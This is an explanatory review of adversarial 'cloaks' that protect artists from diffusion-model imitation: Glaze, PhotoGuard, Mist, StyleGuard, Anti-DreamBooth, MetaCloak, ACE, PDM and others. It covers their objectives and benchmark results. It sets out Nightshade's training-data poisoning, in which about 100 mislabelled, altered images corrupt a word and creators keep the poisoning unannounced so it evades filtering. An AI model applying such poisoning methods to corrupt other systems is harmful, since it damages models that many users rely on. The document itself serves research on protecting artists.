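These figures use a budget of p = 0.05. Raising it to 0.2 increased the artists' success rate with Stable Diffusion only from 93.3% to 96.1%, but made the cloak clearly visible. Over 92% of the surveyed artists accepted a budget of 0.05, and 32.8% would accept even 0.2, which suggests that they took the threat seriously. Several pointed out that they already posted low-resolution or watermarked copies.

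The low rates without Glaze show that the judges did not simply approve of everything. But DALL·E-mega is a weaker generator, and artists called about 30% of its imitations of uncloaked work "protected", presumably because the imitations were poor. A high rating therefore does not prove that the model learned the target style, though an artist may not care why an imitation fails.

Glaze also worked when some of the imitator's training pictures were uncloaked. With only a quarter cloaked, 87.2% of ratings still counted as success. Shan and colleagues argue that a generator blends what it learns, so even a modest shift can put thick Van Gogh brushstrokes into a realistic portrait and make it useless as an imitation. They admit that established artists are harder to protect, because an imitator can train entirely on work posted before Glaze existed.

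### The current version and its stated limits

The 2023 success rates come from tests of an older version of Glaze against older threats. According to the release note quoted in HackerNoon's *New Glaze 2.0 Tool Still Fails to Stop AI From Copying Artwork*, version 2.0 improved protection against Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and SDXL, especially for art with smooth surfaces. In May 2026, the Glaze home page offered version 2.1, a 2024 update that the developers made after other researchers found a way to remove much of the protection.

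The Glaze website calls the tool "not a permanent solution", because a future method could make already posted work vulnerable. It also warns that the changes are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. The Glaze team's note on version 2.1 adds that cloaks are also easier to remove from such art, so cartoonists and anime artists can end up with more visible changes and weaker protection.

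The website also says that Glaze is less effective, or not effective at all, for styles that a generator already knows, such as Impressionism and Van Gogh's. This seems to conflict with the 2023 tests in the table above, which reported 93.3% success for historical artists, including Van Gogh and Monet. But those tests assumed that the imitator retrains the generator on cloaked pictures. The website's account is more realistic for famous styles, because someone who wants a Van Gogh can ask an unmodified model for one.

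### PhotoGuard and its grey target

PhotoGuard uses a simpler target. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) designed it, in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, to stop people from using a generator to alter photographs found online, for example to put two men at a tennis match into a wedding scene. The generator encodes the photograph and starts editing from the resulting latent, without ever training on the photograph.

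The encoder attack in PhotoGuard moves that latent towards the latent of a plain grey image:

δ = argmin of ‖Enc(x + δ) − Enc(y)‖², with no value in δ larger than ε

Here x is the photograph, y is the grey image, and ε is the most any colour value may change, 16 of the 255 brightness steps. Each of 200 rounds moves every colour value two steps in the direction that reduces the distance, then reduces any total change larger than ε to ε. This method is projected gradient descent, and many later cloaks use it.

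Salman and colleagues made 60 edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared each edit of a cloaked photograph with the same edit of the original. Structural similarity (where 1 means identical) averaged 0.58, compared with 0.75 when random noise of the same size replaced the cloak. The edits of cloaked photographs still followed the prompt, so the men wore the wedding suits it asked for, but the pictures looked wrong. A second attack, which takes more computation and works back through several denoising steps as well as the encoder, lowered the similarity to 0.50, and the suits no longer appeared.

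The comparison favours the cloak in one way. For each original photograph, Salman and colleagues searched for a random starting point that gave a realistic edit, then reused it for the cloaked version. A real forger could instead search for a starting point that suits the cloaked photograph.

Shan and colleagues rejected this approach for protecting style because it is meant to erase everything in the picture at once. But the target doesn't have to be black or grey, and another cloak, Mist, was tested with other targets.

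### Which target image Mist should use

*Mist* (Liang and Wu, 2023) is meant to protect paintings against both editing and personalisation. It combines two terms, one that targets the encoder and one that raises the denoiser's training loss. The encoder term is the same as in PhotoGuard, with a budget of 17 brightness steps, but the target image is usually a dense pattern of repeated "MIST" logos.

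They tested how much the target matters by cloaking Van Gogh paintings with four different targets, using only the encoder term, and then training DreamBooth on the cloaked paintings. Precision is roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble the real paintings, so lower is better for the artist. FID measures the distance between the generated and real pictures as groups, so higher is better. The last two columns give the results when the imitator cropped 64 pixels from each edge and enlarged the picture again before training.

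| Target image | Precision | FID | Precision, cropped | FID, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cloak | 0.88 | 274 | 0.88 | 280 |
| Plain black | 0.28 | 326 | 0.84 | 308 |
| Sculpture in the Sistine Chapel | 0.02 | 380 | 0.44 | 336 |
| Architectural structure | 0.00 | 498 | 0.58 | 321 |
| Repeated "MIST" logos | 0.26 | 393 | 0.58 | 354 |

Liang and Wu conclude that high-contrast targets make stronger cloaks and that repetitive targets make cloaks that survive cropping better. They class the logos and the architecture as high in contrast, and the logos and the sculpture as repetitive. The FID figures fit both rules, but the precision figures do not. Before cropping, the low-contrast sculpture had much better precision results than the logos, which were barely better than plain black. The test used only one picture for each combination of traits, so it can't confirm or rule out either rule,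 and Liang and Wu call for larger experiments.

After cropping, the black target was the worst choice by both measures, and it gave almost no protection as measured by precision. Liang and Wu suggest this is because a blank picture has no specific content to put into the latent. A recurring pattern may have a further advantage when someone trains on several cloaked works, because models readily learn whatever their training pictures have in common.

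The encoder term did better than the denoiser term against the personalisation method DreamBooth, but slightly worse against another, textual inversion, and much worse once the imitator cropped the pictures.

### StyleGuard and the statistics of a latent

Glaze compares features position by position, so it needs a redrawn copy of every artwork with the same layout. *StyleGuard* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by matching only the mean and variance of the features, which earlier work on style transfer had linked to style.

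The mean and variance of a latent channel don't depend on where its values are. For example, if a channel holds 1, 3, 1, 3 for one picture and 3, 1, 3, 1 for another, the two differ at every position, but both have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. The target can therefore be any picture in a clearly different style, and StyleGuard picks one at random from another art genre.

The style part of its objective, which the program makes as small as possible, is

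L_style = ‖μ − μ_y‖² + ‖σ − σ_y‖² − ‖μ − μ_c‖² − ‖σ − σ_c‖²

where μ and σ are the mean and variance of the cloaked picture's features, and the subscripts y and c mark those of the target and the original artwork. The program averages this over several encoders. The first two terms pull the cloaked picture towards the target, and the last two push it away from the original.

The formula has an odd consequence. Multiplying out the squares for the mean leaves

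−2μ·(μ_y − μ_c) + a constant

and the same happens for the variance. The loss keeps falling as the statistics move in the direction from the original to the target, even after they have passed the target. Only the budget, here 8 brightness steps, and the other parts of the objective stop them. StyleGuard therefore uses the target as a direction more than as a destination.

Two further terms raise the error of denoisers and of programs an imitator might use to clean the pictures. Li and colleagues tested the whole method on 40 artists from WikiArt, with ten training works each. When DreamBooth trained on the cloaked files as posted, precision was 0.00, compared with 0.15 for Glaze and 0.60 for uncloaked work. The comparison with Glaze is inexact because Glaze limits visible change differently.

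The style term contributed little to that result. The denoiser term alone already reached a precision of 0.03, and adding the style term lowered it to 0.01, although FID rose from 348 to 389. StyleGuard needs far more computing than the first version of Glaze, taking about 20 minutes per picture on a machine with eight graphics processors.

Li and colleagues name LoRA as a weakness. With LoRA on Stable Diffusion 2.1, precision was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for clean pictures. This is still a large reduction, but the weakness matters because most imitators are likely to use LoRA.

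### How Nightshade attacks a word

Nightshade, from the same laboratory as Glaze, also uses feature matching. It is meant to damage what a model draws for any user who enters an ordinary word, whereas Glaze is meant to spoil the imitation of one artist.

In the Nightshade user guide's example, the tool alters an artist's picture of a car so that it still looks like a car but its encoded features resemble those of a cow. Unlike a disguise, this attack depends on the caption, which says "car". A model that trains on the pair learns to connect that word with the latent of a cow, and after enough such pairs it may draw a car with four legs and a tail.

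*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) matches each altered picture to a generated picture of the wrong subject, with an LPIPS budget of 0.07, slightly looser than Glaze's. Earlier attacks of this kind typically needed altered pictures to make up nearly 20% of the training set, which is impractical when the set contains billions of images. But only a small part of such a set concerns any one subject, so by targeting a single word, *Nightshade* could corrupt it with about 100 altered pictures.

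Because of this need for concentration, the user guide advises artists to give each picture one accurate tag, repeat that word in the caption or nearby text, and make all pictures of cars point to the same wrong subject. It also advises them not to announce that a picture contains Nightshade, since developers could then filter it out.

Nightshade (2024) protects artists only indirectly, by making unlicensed training data riskier to use. Its download page advises artists whose style someone might imitate not to post pictures treated with Nightshade alone. It recommends applying Nightshade first and Glaze second, even though the two partly interfere with each other and the combined changes may be more visible.

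### What the methods assume about the encoder

All five methods compute the cloak with encoders that the artist can run, and depend on the imitator's encoder responding in a similar way. PhotoGuard makes the strictest assumption, since its tests used the same encoder that the cloak was computed with. Mist also starts from Stable Diffusion's encoder. Liang and Wu showed examples of Mist working on two commercial services, Scenario.gg and NovelAI, but gave no success rates. Nightshade relies on the same downloaded models as Glaze.

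For Glaze, Shan and colleagues also began by assuming that the artist and the imitator use the same encoder. They then tested cloaks computed with two encoders of a different design, one trained only on faces, against imitation with Stable Diffusion. Artists still judged the work protected in more than 90% of cases. In a separate test of Scenario.gg, whose model the researchers did not know, the rate was about 92%. These results are encouraging, but they come from the generators of 2022 and 2023, and Scenario.gg may well have used Stable Diffusion.

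StyleGuard is designed for cases where the imitator's encoder is unknown, so it uses several encoders at once, including Stable Diffusion's and two from CLIP models. Cloaks made with Stable Diffusion 1.4 kept 92.4% of their FID on version 2.1, compared with 76.5% for Anti-DreamBooth, an older cloak that targets training. These percentages exaggerate how well the cloaks transfer. Uncloaked pictures in the main experiment had an FID of 234 and cloaked ones 429, so a cloak that had stopped working entirely would still keep about 55%. The LoRA test on SDXL is more convincing, with precision falling from 0.72 to 0.00.

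Many imitators and forgers no longer run a public model. *MIRAGE* (2026) points out that the most powerful image editors are available only as online services, so an artist can't inspect the encoder or work back through it to compute a cloak.

Salman and colleagues noted in 2023 that no cloak would carry over perfectly to future models. They proposed that model developers offer a tool for cloaking pictures and train each new model to respond to old cloaks as earlier models did. Artists would no longer have to guess which encoder a model uses, but their protection would depend on the cooperation of every company whose model an imitator might choose.

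## Cloaks that disrupt the training process

Encoder cloaks such as Glaze's change the latent that a model receives. Other cloaks are meant to disrupt the model's training on that latent. Their designers use the noise-prediction loss, which textual inversion, DreamBooth and LoRA all minimize, to look for a slight change to the picture that makes training on it fail. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that raise this loss, methods that change its target and one that reverses a gradient derived from it.

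### What a model learns from an error

In each training step, the program adds noise ε to a latent and the denoiser returns its prediction, ε̂ = ε_θ(z_t, t, c). The residual is the difference between the two:

r = ε̂ − ε

For Stable Diffusion at 512 by 512 pixels, r is a list of 16,384 numbers, one for each number in the latent. The loss for this step is the sum of their squares, L = ‖r‖².

To lower the loss, the program has to know how it depends on each weight. The true noise doesn't depend on the weights, so for a single weight θ_k the chain rule gives

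∂L/∂θ_k = Σ_i 2r_i · ∂ε̂_i/∂θ_k

The factors ∂ε̂_i/∂θ_k form a large table, J, with one row for each predicted number and one column for each weight. It records how much a small change in any weight would change any part of the prediction. In terms of J, the gradient for all the weights at once is

∇_θ L = 2Jᵀr

Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The residual determines which parts of the prediction need to change and by how much, and J determines how the weights can change them. If the residual is zero, the weights don't change.

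Park and colleagues point out that J depends on which weights the imitator trains, such as all of the denoiser's weights or only the small LoRA matrices. The residual is the same in either case at the start of training, so an artist can compute it with a public model without knowing the imitator's method. The residual then changes as training updates the weights.

### Small steps within a budget

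The methods below mostly compute a cloak with projected gradient steps, as PhotoGuard does. To raise the loss, the program repeats the update

x ← Π(x + α·sign(∇_x L))

Using only the sign of the gradient moves every colour value up or down by the same amount, α. The projection, Π, moves any value that exceeds the budget back to the limit.

Suppose a colour value starts at 100, the budget is 8 brightness steps and α is 1. If the sign stays positive, the value reaches 108 after eight rounds and stays there. If the sign later turns negative, the value can fall, but never below 92. To lower a loss instead of raising it, the program subtracts the step.

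### AdvDM raises the loss

*Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvDM, which is meant to alter an artwork so that the model assigns it a low probability. Computing that probability is impractical for a diffusion model, so AdvDM raises the training loss instead. The loss is an upper bound on the negative logarithm of the probability, but raising an upper bound does not force the negative logarithm itself to rise. This reasoning therefore motivates the method but does not prove that it works.

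The loss is an average over all time steps and all possible draws of noise, which is too much to compute for every update. In each round, AdvDM instead draws one time step and one sample of noise, then adjusts the picture to raise the loss for that draw. Liang and colleagues used 40 rounds with a step size of 1 and a budget of 8, which took about six seconds per picture. Using 1,000 rounds gave a stronger cloak but took nearly three minutes.

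They tested the effect of the budget by training textual inversion on photographs of aeroplanes. Precision fell from 0.66 without a cloak to 0.09 with a budget of 4 and 0.04 with a budget of 8. Liang and Wu later used the same loss as the denoiser term in Mist.

AdvDM computes its cloak against a model whose weights are fixed. Textual inversion also keeps the weights fixed, but DreamBooth adjusts them to reduce the errors that the cloak causes.

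### Anti-DreamBooth trains a surrogate alongside the cloak

Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, took this adjustment into account. They wanted to protect people from fake photographs of themselves, and wrote the task as two nested problems:

choose the cloaks δ to maximise L(θ*, x), where θ* = argmin over θ of Σ L_DB(θ, x + δ)

In the inner problem, the imitator trains a model with DreamBooth on the cloaked pictures, minimizing the loss L_DB to reach the weights θ*. In the outer problem, the defender chooses cloaks that make the resulting model predict noise badly on the clean originals, x. An exact solution would require a new training run for every small change to a cloak.

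A simple shortcut is to train a surrogate once on clean pictures of the person and then raise its loss on the pictures to be posted. But the imitator's model will have trained on cloaked pictures, so this surrogate is a poor stand-in for it. Le and colleagues got better results in most of their tests by alternating between the surrogate and the cloaks:

1. The program copies the current surrogate and trains the copy briefly on clean pictures.
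2. It changes the cloaks to raise the copy's loss.
3. It discards the copy and trains the surrogate itself on the newly cloaked pictures.
4. It repeats the cycle, so the surrogate goes through something like the imitator's training while the cloaks adapt to it.

In a test with 40 people, each model generated six pictures per person. Viewers judged an average of 4.72 to be of good quality when the training photographs were clean and 0.42 when they were cloaked. The method needs most of the training pictures to be cloaked. When all four were cloaked, a face detector found no face in 63% of the generated pictures. The rate fell to 29% with two cloaked pictures and 8% with one, almost the same as the 7% with none.

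### MetaCloak uses several surrogates and random image changes

*MetaCloak* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) identified two weaknesses in this approach. The alternating procedure still trains its copy on clean pictures, which the imitator may not have. The cloaks also lose much of their effect when the imitator blurs the pictures slightly before training.

To make the cloak less dependent on one particular training run, MetaCloak prepares five surrogates and stops them at different stages. If the longest run had 1,000 steps, for example, the five would stop after 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000. The program then repeats the following cycle 4,000 times:

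1. It picks a surrogate, copies it and trains the copy for one step on the cloaked pictures, to see how the current cloaks would affect training.
2. It changes the cloaked pictures at random, by blurring, mirroring, cropping or resizing them.
3. It computes the copy's loss on the changed pictures, works back through those changes to the original pixels, and adjusts the cloaks to raise the loss.
4. It trains the chosen surrogate a little on the cloaked pictures and returns it to the pool.

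The calculation extends only one step ahead because working back through all 1,000 or so steps of DreamBooth would need more memory than most machines have. Even with this compromise, it takes about three hours on a graphics processor.

Liu and colleagues tested the two additions separately and together on faces, with an imitator who blurred, mirrored, cropped and resized the pictures. A face detector's average confidence that a face was present was 0.90 for clean pictures and 0.88 for an Anti-DreamBooth cloak. Adding the pool of surrogates lowered it to 0.79, adding the random changes lowered it to 0.52, and adding both lowered it to 0.43. Most of the gain therefore came from the random changes. The test favours the method, though, because the imitator's changes came from the same set used to make the cloaks.

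The cloak also worked on the commercial training service Replicate, where the detector's score fell from 98.9% to 21.8% when the service retrained the whole model. The cloak did less damage when the service used LoRA. Liu and colleagues suspect that LoRA trains too few parameters to overfit to the cloak.

### SDS(-) lowers the loss

*Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* begins with a cheaper way to compute the gradient. The picture x affects the loss through the noisy latent z_t and then through the denoiser, so the chain rule gives

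∇_x L = 2(∂z_t/∂x)ᵀ (∂ε̂/∂z_t)ᵀ r

The middle factor is the expensive one, because the program has to work back through the entire denoiser. *Toward effective protection* leaves it out and keeps

(∂z_t/∂x)ᵀ r

apart from a weighting for the time step. The program still runs the denoiser to get r, but only works back through the encoder. This shortcut comes from score distillation, a technique in which a trained diffusion model guides the creation of something else. It doubles the speed and halves the memory. Little protection is lost, presumably because the encoder is the part that such attacks mainly affect.

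SDS(-) reverses the direction, changing the picture to lower the loss. This ought to help an imitator, but in the experiments it blurred the pictures that the model produced. The cloaks were also less conspicuous, with patterns that followed the edges already in the picture. A likely explanation for the blurring is that noise is easier to predict on a smooth latent than on a detailed one. The program can then lower the loss by removing detail from the latent, which leaves the imitator's model less to copy.

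If a cloak can work by raising the loss or by lowering it, the size of the loss can't determine whether it works. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (Ye, Chen and Wang, 2025) compared eight cloaks, including the four described so far, and none did best on every measure.

### ACE gives every picture the same error

Le and colleagues had already suspected that cloaks made by raising the loss of each picture separately might push the model in different directions and partly cancel out. They tried pulling all the pictures towards a common target, but this version gave almost no protection.

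Zheng, Liang and Wu (2023), in *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization*, made the idea work with a method called ACE, short for "attacking with consistent errors". It minimises

E‖ε̂ − T‖²

where T is the latent of one fixed target image, a dense, high-contrast pattern adapted from the one in Mist. The earlier version had kept the term that raises the loss and added a pull on a partly denoised latent. ACE only pulls on the prediction itself. This is an odd thing to do, since T describes a picture and ε̂ is supposed to describe noise, and Zheng and colleagues admit that the objective has no intuitive meaning in the theory of diffusion models.

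One proposed explanation for why this kind of cloak works is that the model learns to cancel the error the cloak causes. The cloak makes the original model's predictions wrong in a certain pattern. During personalisation, the model learns a correction with the opposite pattern, which lowers the loss on the cloaked pictures. The correction remains when the imitator generates new pictures, but there is no cloak for it to cancel, so its pattern appears in the output.

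A simple case shows why a shared pattern could do more harm. Suppose each residual has only two numbers, and training can only add the same correction, b, to every prediction. The total loss is lowest when b is minus the average residual.

| | Scattered errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Residuals of four cloaked pictures | (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | (1, 0) four times |
| Total loss before training | 4 | 4 |
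| Correction learned, b | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Total loss after training | 4 | 0 |
| Error added to a clean prediction | none | (−1, 0) |

The cloaks in both columns raise the loss equally, but only the shared error has a lasting effect on the model. The same reasoning applies to the gradient 2Jᵀr: if J is similar for all the pictures, their combined effect depends on the average of their residuals, and scattered residuals cancel out. A real model can do more than add a constant, so it can also learn errors that differ between pictures. However, it has to learn each of them separately.

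Zheng and colleagues support this account by comparing the error that ACE causes in the original model with the error that the personalised model makes on clean pictures. The cosine similarity between the two was −0.30, on a scale where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. The negative sign fits the explanation, but the errors are far from exact opposites. ACE's practical advantage over Anti-DreamBooth was also modest. In a survey of 1,304 artists who compared the results of the two cloaks, ACE produced the worse imitation in 55% of examples.

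### The target residual projection loss

Park and colleagues use the residual to combine these ideas. They choose a target image and compute its residual, r_t (t for "target", not time step), with an unmodified copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaging over 20 time steps with five draws of noise each. They then look for a cloak that pushes the cloaked picture's residual, r_p, in the direction of r_t.

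The obvious objective is to make the two residuals equal by minimising the squared distance between them. Multiplying out the square gives

‖r_p − r_t‖² = ‖r_p‖² − 2(r_p · r_t) + ‖r_t‖²

The last term is constant because r_t is fixed. The middle term gets smaller as r_p grows in the direction of r_t, which is what the artist wants. But the first term, ‖r_p‖², is the imitator's training loss, so minimising the whole expression also makes the cloaked picture easier to learn, at least for the original model.

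Making the target longer reduces this side effect. With kr_t in place of r_t, the part of the expression that the cloak can change is

‖r_p‖² − 2k(r_p · r_t)

and as k grows, the second term outweighs the first. In the limit, only the alignment term remains. Dividing it by the length of r_t, so that only the target's direction matters, gives the target residual projection (TRP) loss:

L_TRP = −(r_p · r_t)/‖r_t‖

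Minimising this loss makes the component of r_p along r_t as large as the budget allows. The size of the other components doesn't matter.

For example, take r_t = (4, 0) and r_p = (1, 4). The three terms of the expansion are 17, −8 and 16, and they add up to 25, the squared distance between the two points. Now let each objective move r_p by 2.5 units in the direction it favours most:

| Objective | New r_p | Component along r_t | Imitator's loss, ‖r_p‖² |
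|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | (1, 4) | 1 | 17 |
| Raise the loss, as in AdvDM | (1.61, 6.43) | 1.61 | 43.9 |
| Minimise the squared distance | (2.5, 2) | 2.5 | 10.25 |
| Minimise the TRP loss | (3.5, 4) | 3.5 | 28.25 |

Raising the loss mostly enlarges the second component, which is unrelated to the target. If another picture starts at (1, −4), the same objective pushes its second component the other way, and the two changes cancel on average. Minimising the squared distance moves r_p towards the target, but most of the step shrinks the second component. It would also stop at (4, 0), while the TRP loss keeps pushing. In practice, a program can't move a residual freely because it can only change the pixels.

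Park and colleagues tested the choice by training LoRA on images cloaked with a budget of 12. In the next table, T is ACE's target latent. Face likeness combines how often a detector finds a face with how closely that face resembles the person, and lower likeness means better protection.

| Target direction | Objective | Length of r_p | Face likeness | Style likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cloak | None | 40.5 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
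| None | Raise the loss | 57.4 | 0.346 | 0.383 |
| T | Squared distance (ACE) | 48.5 | 0.255 | 0.311 |
| T | Projection | 51.4 | 0.247 | 0.307 |
| r_t | Squared distance | 33.2 | 0.360 | 0.315 |
| r_t | Projection (TRP) | 52.1 | 0.069 | 0.157 |

ACE fits the same scheme because ε̂ = r_p + ε, so its objective is the squared distance between r_p and T − ε. Over many draws of noise, T − ε averages to T.

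The residual lengths agree with the algebra. Matching r_t made the residual shorter than it is for clean pictures, and the protection was weak. A bigger budget didn't help much. With budgets of 4 and 8, matching gave a slightly better likeness of the face than no cloak. Raising the loss produced the longest residual but little protection, so a long residual isn't enough to protect a picture.

However, the projection helped a great deal only in combination with r_t and made hardly any difference with ACE's target, so the algebra can't be the whole explanation. Park and colleagues argue that the target image's residual is a better direction than its latent because it is the same kind of quantity as r_p. They also found that the personalised model's errors on the cloaked pictures still pointed partly along r_t after training. This shows that the error survives training, but it doesn't directly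 show that the model learned the opposite correction and reproduced it in new pictures.

The TRP loss is also simpler to use than Anti-DreamBooth or MetaCloak because it doesn't require training a surrogate. Making a cloak with 100 projected gradient steps takes about 10 seconds on a consumer graphics processor. MetaCloak needed nearly 28 minutes on the same machine.

### A diffusion model that produces cloaks

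Ten seconds per picture still adds up for an artist with a large portfolio. Park and colleagues therefore trained a network, the protective diffusion model (PDM), to produce the cloak directly. Earlier networks of this kind produced a cloak in a single pass, but PDM starts from random noise and refines it into a cloak over 50 steps, much as an image generator refines noise into a picture. At each step, it receives the clean artwork, r_t and the unfinished cloak.

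The training has three parts:

1. **Making examples.** A program computes 10,000 cloaks by minimising the TRP loss, half of them for faces and half for paintings. It varies the step size and the number of steps, so that PDM sees a range of good cloaks and not one fixed answer for each picture.
2. **Imitating them.** The program adds noise to these cloaks, and PDM learns to recover them. It learns what effective cloaks look like, but nothing in this stage measures whether its own cloaks work.
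3. **Improving on them.** PDM now generates its own cloaks. The program adds each one to its picture, computes the TRP loss and adjusts PDM's weights to lower it. Working back through all 50 steps would take too much memory, so it does this for only two randomly chosen steps. It skips the first 30% of the steps, when the cloak is still mostly noise.

The third part deals with purification, meaning any processing an imitator uses to remove a cloak before training. Before computing the loss, the program either leaves the cloaked picture alone or applies one random change: JPEG compression, shrinking and enlarging, or added noise. This pushes PDM towards producing cloaks that still work after such changes. MetaCloak uses a similar idea but has to repeat the calculation for every new set of pictures, whereas PDM does so once, during its own training.

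All the training took about 34 hours of processor time. Afterwards, PDM makes a cloak in 1.04 seconds. It has only 36 million weights and no longer needs to run Stable Diffusion or compute gradients. With five steps instead of 50, it takes 0.16 seconds and keeps most of the protection.

Both training stages were necessary. The full model reduced style likeness to 0.145, slightly below the 0.157 of the 100-step calculation it had learned from. Likeness was 0.270 without the third part and 0.310 without the imitation stage. A single fixed cloak for all pictures lowered likeness only to 0.356, so the cloak has to suit the artwork.

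Training with random purification also clearly improved protection. After JPEG compression, face likeness was 0.123 for the full model and 0.209 for a version trained without purification. The full model also did better against blurring and WebP compression, which its training had not included, and it gave stronger protection even on unpurified pictures. Park and colleagues suspect that the random changes keep the cloak from depending too closely on the original model's weights, which change as soon as the imitator starts training.

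In these tests, the imitator's purification isn't tailored to the protection method. If PDM becomes public, as Park and colleagues intend, an imitator could use it to produce thousands of pairs of clean and cloaked pictures and train another network to undo the cloaking. Park and colleagues did not test PDM against such an attack.

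## Measuring protection and why it differs between artworks

To test a cloak, researchers personalise one model on cloaked pictures and another on the clean originals, then compare what the two models generate. They also measure how visible the cloak is. Which cloak scores best can depend on the measure, and average scores hide large differences between artworks.

### How visible a cloak is

The perturbation budget limits only the largest change to any colour value. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, measures the typical change:

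PSNR = 20·log₁₀(255/d)

Here d is the root-mean-square difference between the two pictures, in brightness steps. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. If a cloak changed every value by 12 steps, its PSNR would be about 26.5 decibels. Cloaks with a budget of 12 usually have a PSNR between 33 and 35 decibels, a typical change of about five steps.

PSNR treats a change in a clear sky like a change in dense foliage, although people notice changes in smooth areas more easily. LPIPS, which Glaze uses to limit how much it alters an image, is meant to account for this better, and a lower value means a less visible cloak. *Nearly Zero-Cost Protection Against Mimicry by Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that a map of LPIPS values across a picture agreed well with where people notice distortion.

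### Loss of style and loss of quality

An imitation can fail because the model draws a clean picture in the wrong style, or because distortion makes the picture unusable. These two failures need different measurements.

The usual measure of style is the Contrastive Style Descriptor, or CSD. Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, trained this network on 511,921 web images with 3,840 tags for artists, media and movements. It turns each picture into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists more alike for pictures that share a tag. The score for two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their lists, a and b:

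CSD = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖)

A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. Somepalli and colleagues searched a collection of work by 1,119 artists for the closest match to each of 16,006 paintings, and the match was by the same artist 65% of the time.

They also suggested that a score below 0.5 means an artist's style is absent and one above 0.8 means it is present. These cut-offs don't work for every artist. *When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (Frochte, 2026) compared genuine works by 89 artists and found that 20 of them had works that scored closer to another artist's than to each other. Two landscapes by Isaac Levitan typically scored 0.289 with each other but 0.319 with works by Ivan Shishkin. After a model was trained on Levitan's paintings with LoRA, 51 of the 60 pictures it generated scored closer to Shishkin's work than to Levitan's.

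Studies of cloaks mostly avoid this problem by comparing imitations of the same artist with and without a cloak. Frochte points out that the test does not apply to such comparisons. Even so, a lower score for Levitan could mean the pictures look less like Russian landscape painting in general.

Measures of image quality can also be unreliable or hard to interpret. BRISQUE measures statistical signs of distortion, and a higher score should mean a worse picture. But Ahn, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models*, warn that it was designed for photographs and common faults such as blur, so it may be unreliable for art. CLIP-IQA estimates quality using the image-recognition model CLIP, and a lower score means a worse picture. FID measures the distance between groups of generated and real pictures, and it can rise either because the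 style changed or because the quality fell.

Many researchers therefore prefer human judges. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports separate surveys on style and quality, covering ten artists. Each question paired an imitation of cloaked work with an imitation of clean work, and five people chose between them. People would prefer the imitation of cloaked work about half of the time if the cloak did nothing, and almost never if it worked perfectly. With Glaze 1.1.1, they preferred it about 30% of the time, even though the researchers had not tried to remove the cloak.

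The two surveys gave very similar results, perhaps because cloaks damage style and quality together, or because people find it hard to ignore distortion when they judge style. The judges were online workers because most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to join a study that showed the limits of protective tools.

### Ten cloaks at the same budget

In November 2026, Park and colleagues compared their protective diffusion model (PDM) with nine other cloaks, all with a budget of 12 brightness steps. They used four WikiArt paintings by each of 20 artists. For each artist, they trained a LoRA for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the four cloaked paintings, generated 16 pictures and compared these with the clean paintings using CSD, where a lower score means more protection.

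| Cloak | CSD | LPIPS | PSNR | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.379 | – | – | – |
| AdvDM | 0.359 | 0.137 | 34.8 | 11.1 |
| MetaCloak | 0.330 | 0.165 | 34.3 | 1,667 |
| ACE | 0.329 | 0.107 | 35.1 | 33.6 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.324 | 0.144 | 34.4 | 92.4 |
| SDS(-) | 0.293 | 0.094 | 35.0 | 5.5 |
| Mist | 0.263 | 0.114 | 34.4 | 11.3 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.254 | 0.115 | 34.3 | 4.3 |
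| PDM, reduced strength | 0.207 | 0.123 | 34.8 | 1.0 |
| PDM | 0.156 | 0.164 | 33.2 | 1.0 |

Two other cloaks, CAAT and RID, scored 0.351 and 0.374, but the released version of RID was trained only on faces. PDM also used less memory than any cloak except RID, at 2.8 gigabytes compared with 4.6 to 18.6 for the cloaks that need a new calculation for each picture.

At full strength, PDM gave by far the best protection but was also one of the most visible cloaks. Park and colleagues therefore weakened it to about the visibility of the others, and it still protected best. The weakened cloak was slightly more visible than PhotoGuard and Mist by LPIPS, but slightly less visible by PSNR.

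The small differences in the middle of the table mean little. For the first ten artists alone, ACE scored 0.323 and Anti-DreamBooth 0.341, which reverses their order in the table. AdvDM's small advantage over no cloak is also doubtful, because its imitations were slightly closer to the artists' work than the uncloaked ones on a second similarity measure, based on CLIP.

The July 2025 benchmark by Ye and colleagues offers a partial check. They used DreamBooth on 50 groups of WikiArt paintings, each with four cloaked paintings, and tested perturbation budgets from 4 to 16. They measured image quality but did not measure style separately.

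| Cloak | FID, Ye and colleagues | CLIP-IQA, Ye and colleagues | BRISQUE, Ye and colleagues | FID, Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 321 | 0.721 | 20.0 | 137 |
| AdvDM | 379 | 0.542 | 9.7 | 139 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 393 | 0.487 | 9.8 | 145 |
| MetaCloak | 395 | 0.465 | 18.1 | 140 |
| PhotoGuard | 406 | 0.515 | 25.0 | 192 |
| Mist | 411 | 0.489 | 23.6 | 194 |

Mist and PhotoGuard ranked above the other three by FID in both studies. MetaCloak and AdvDM clearly raised FID in the 2025 benchmark but hardly did so in the 2026 comparison. The two studies' FID values are not comparable. Park and colleagues measured the distance to about 5,000 paintings by other artists, so their FID mainly shows whether the generated images still look like paintings.

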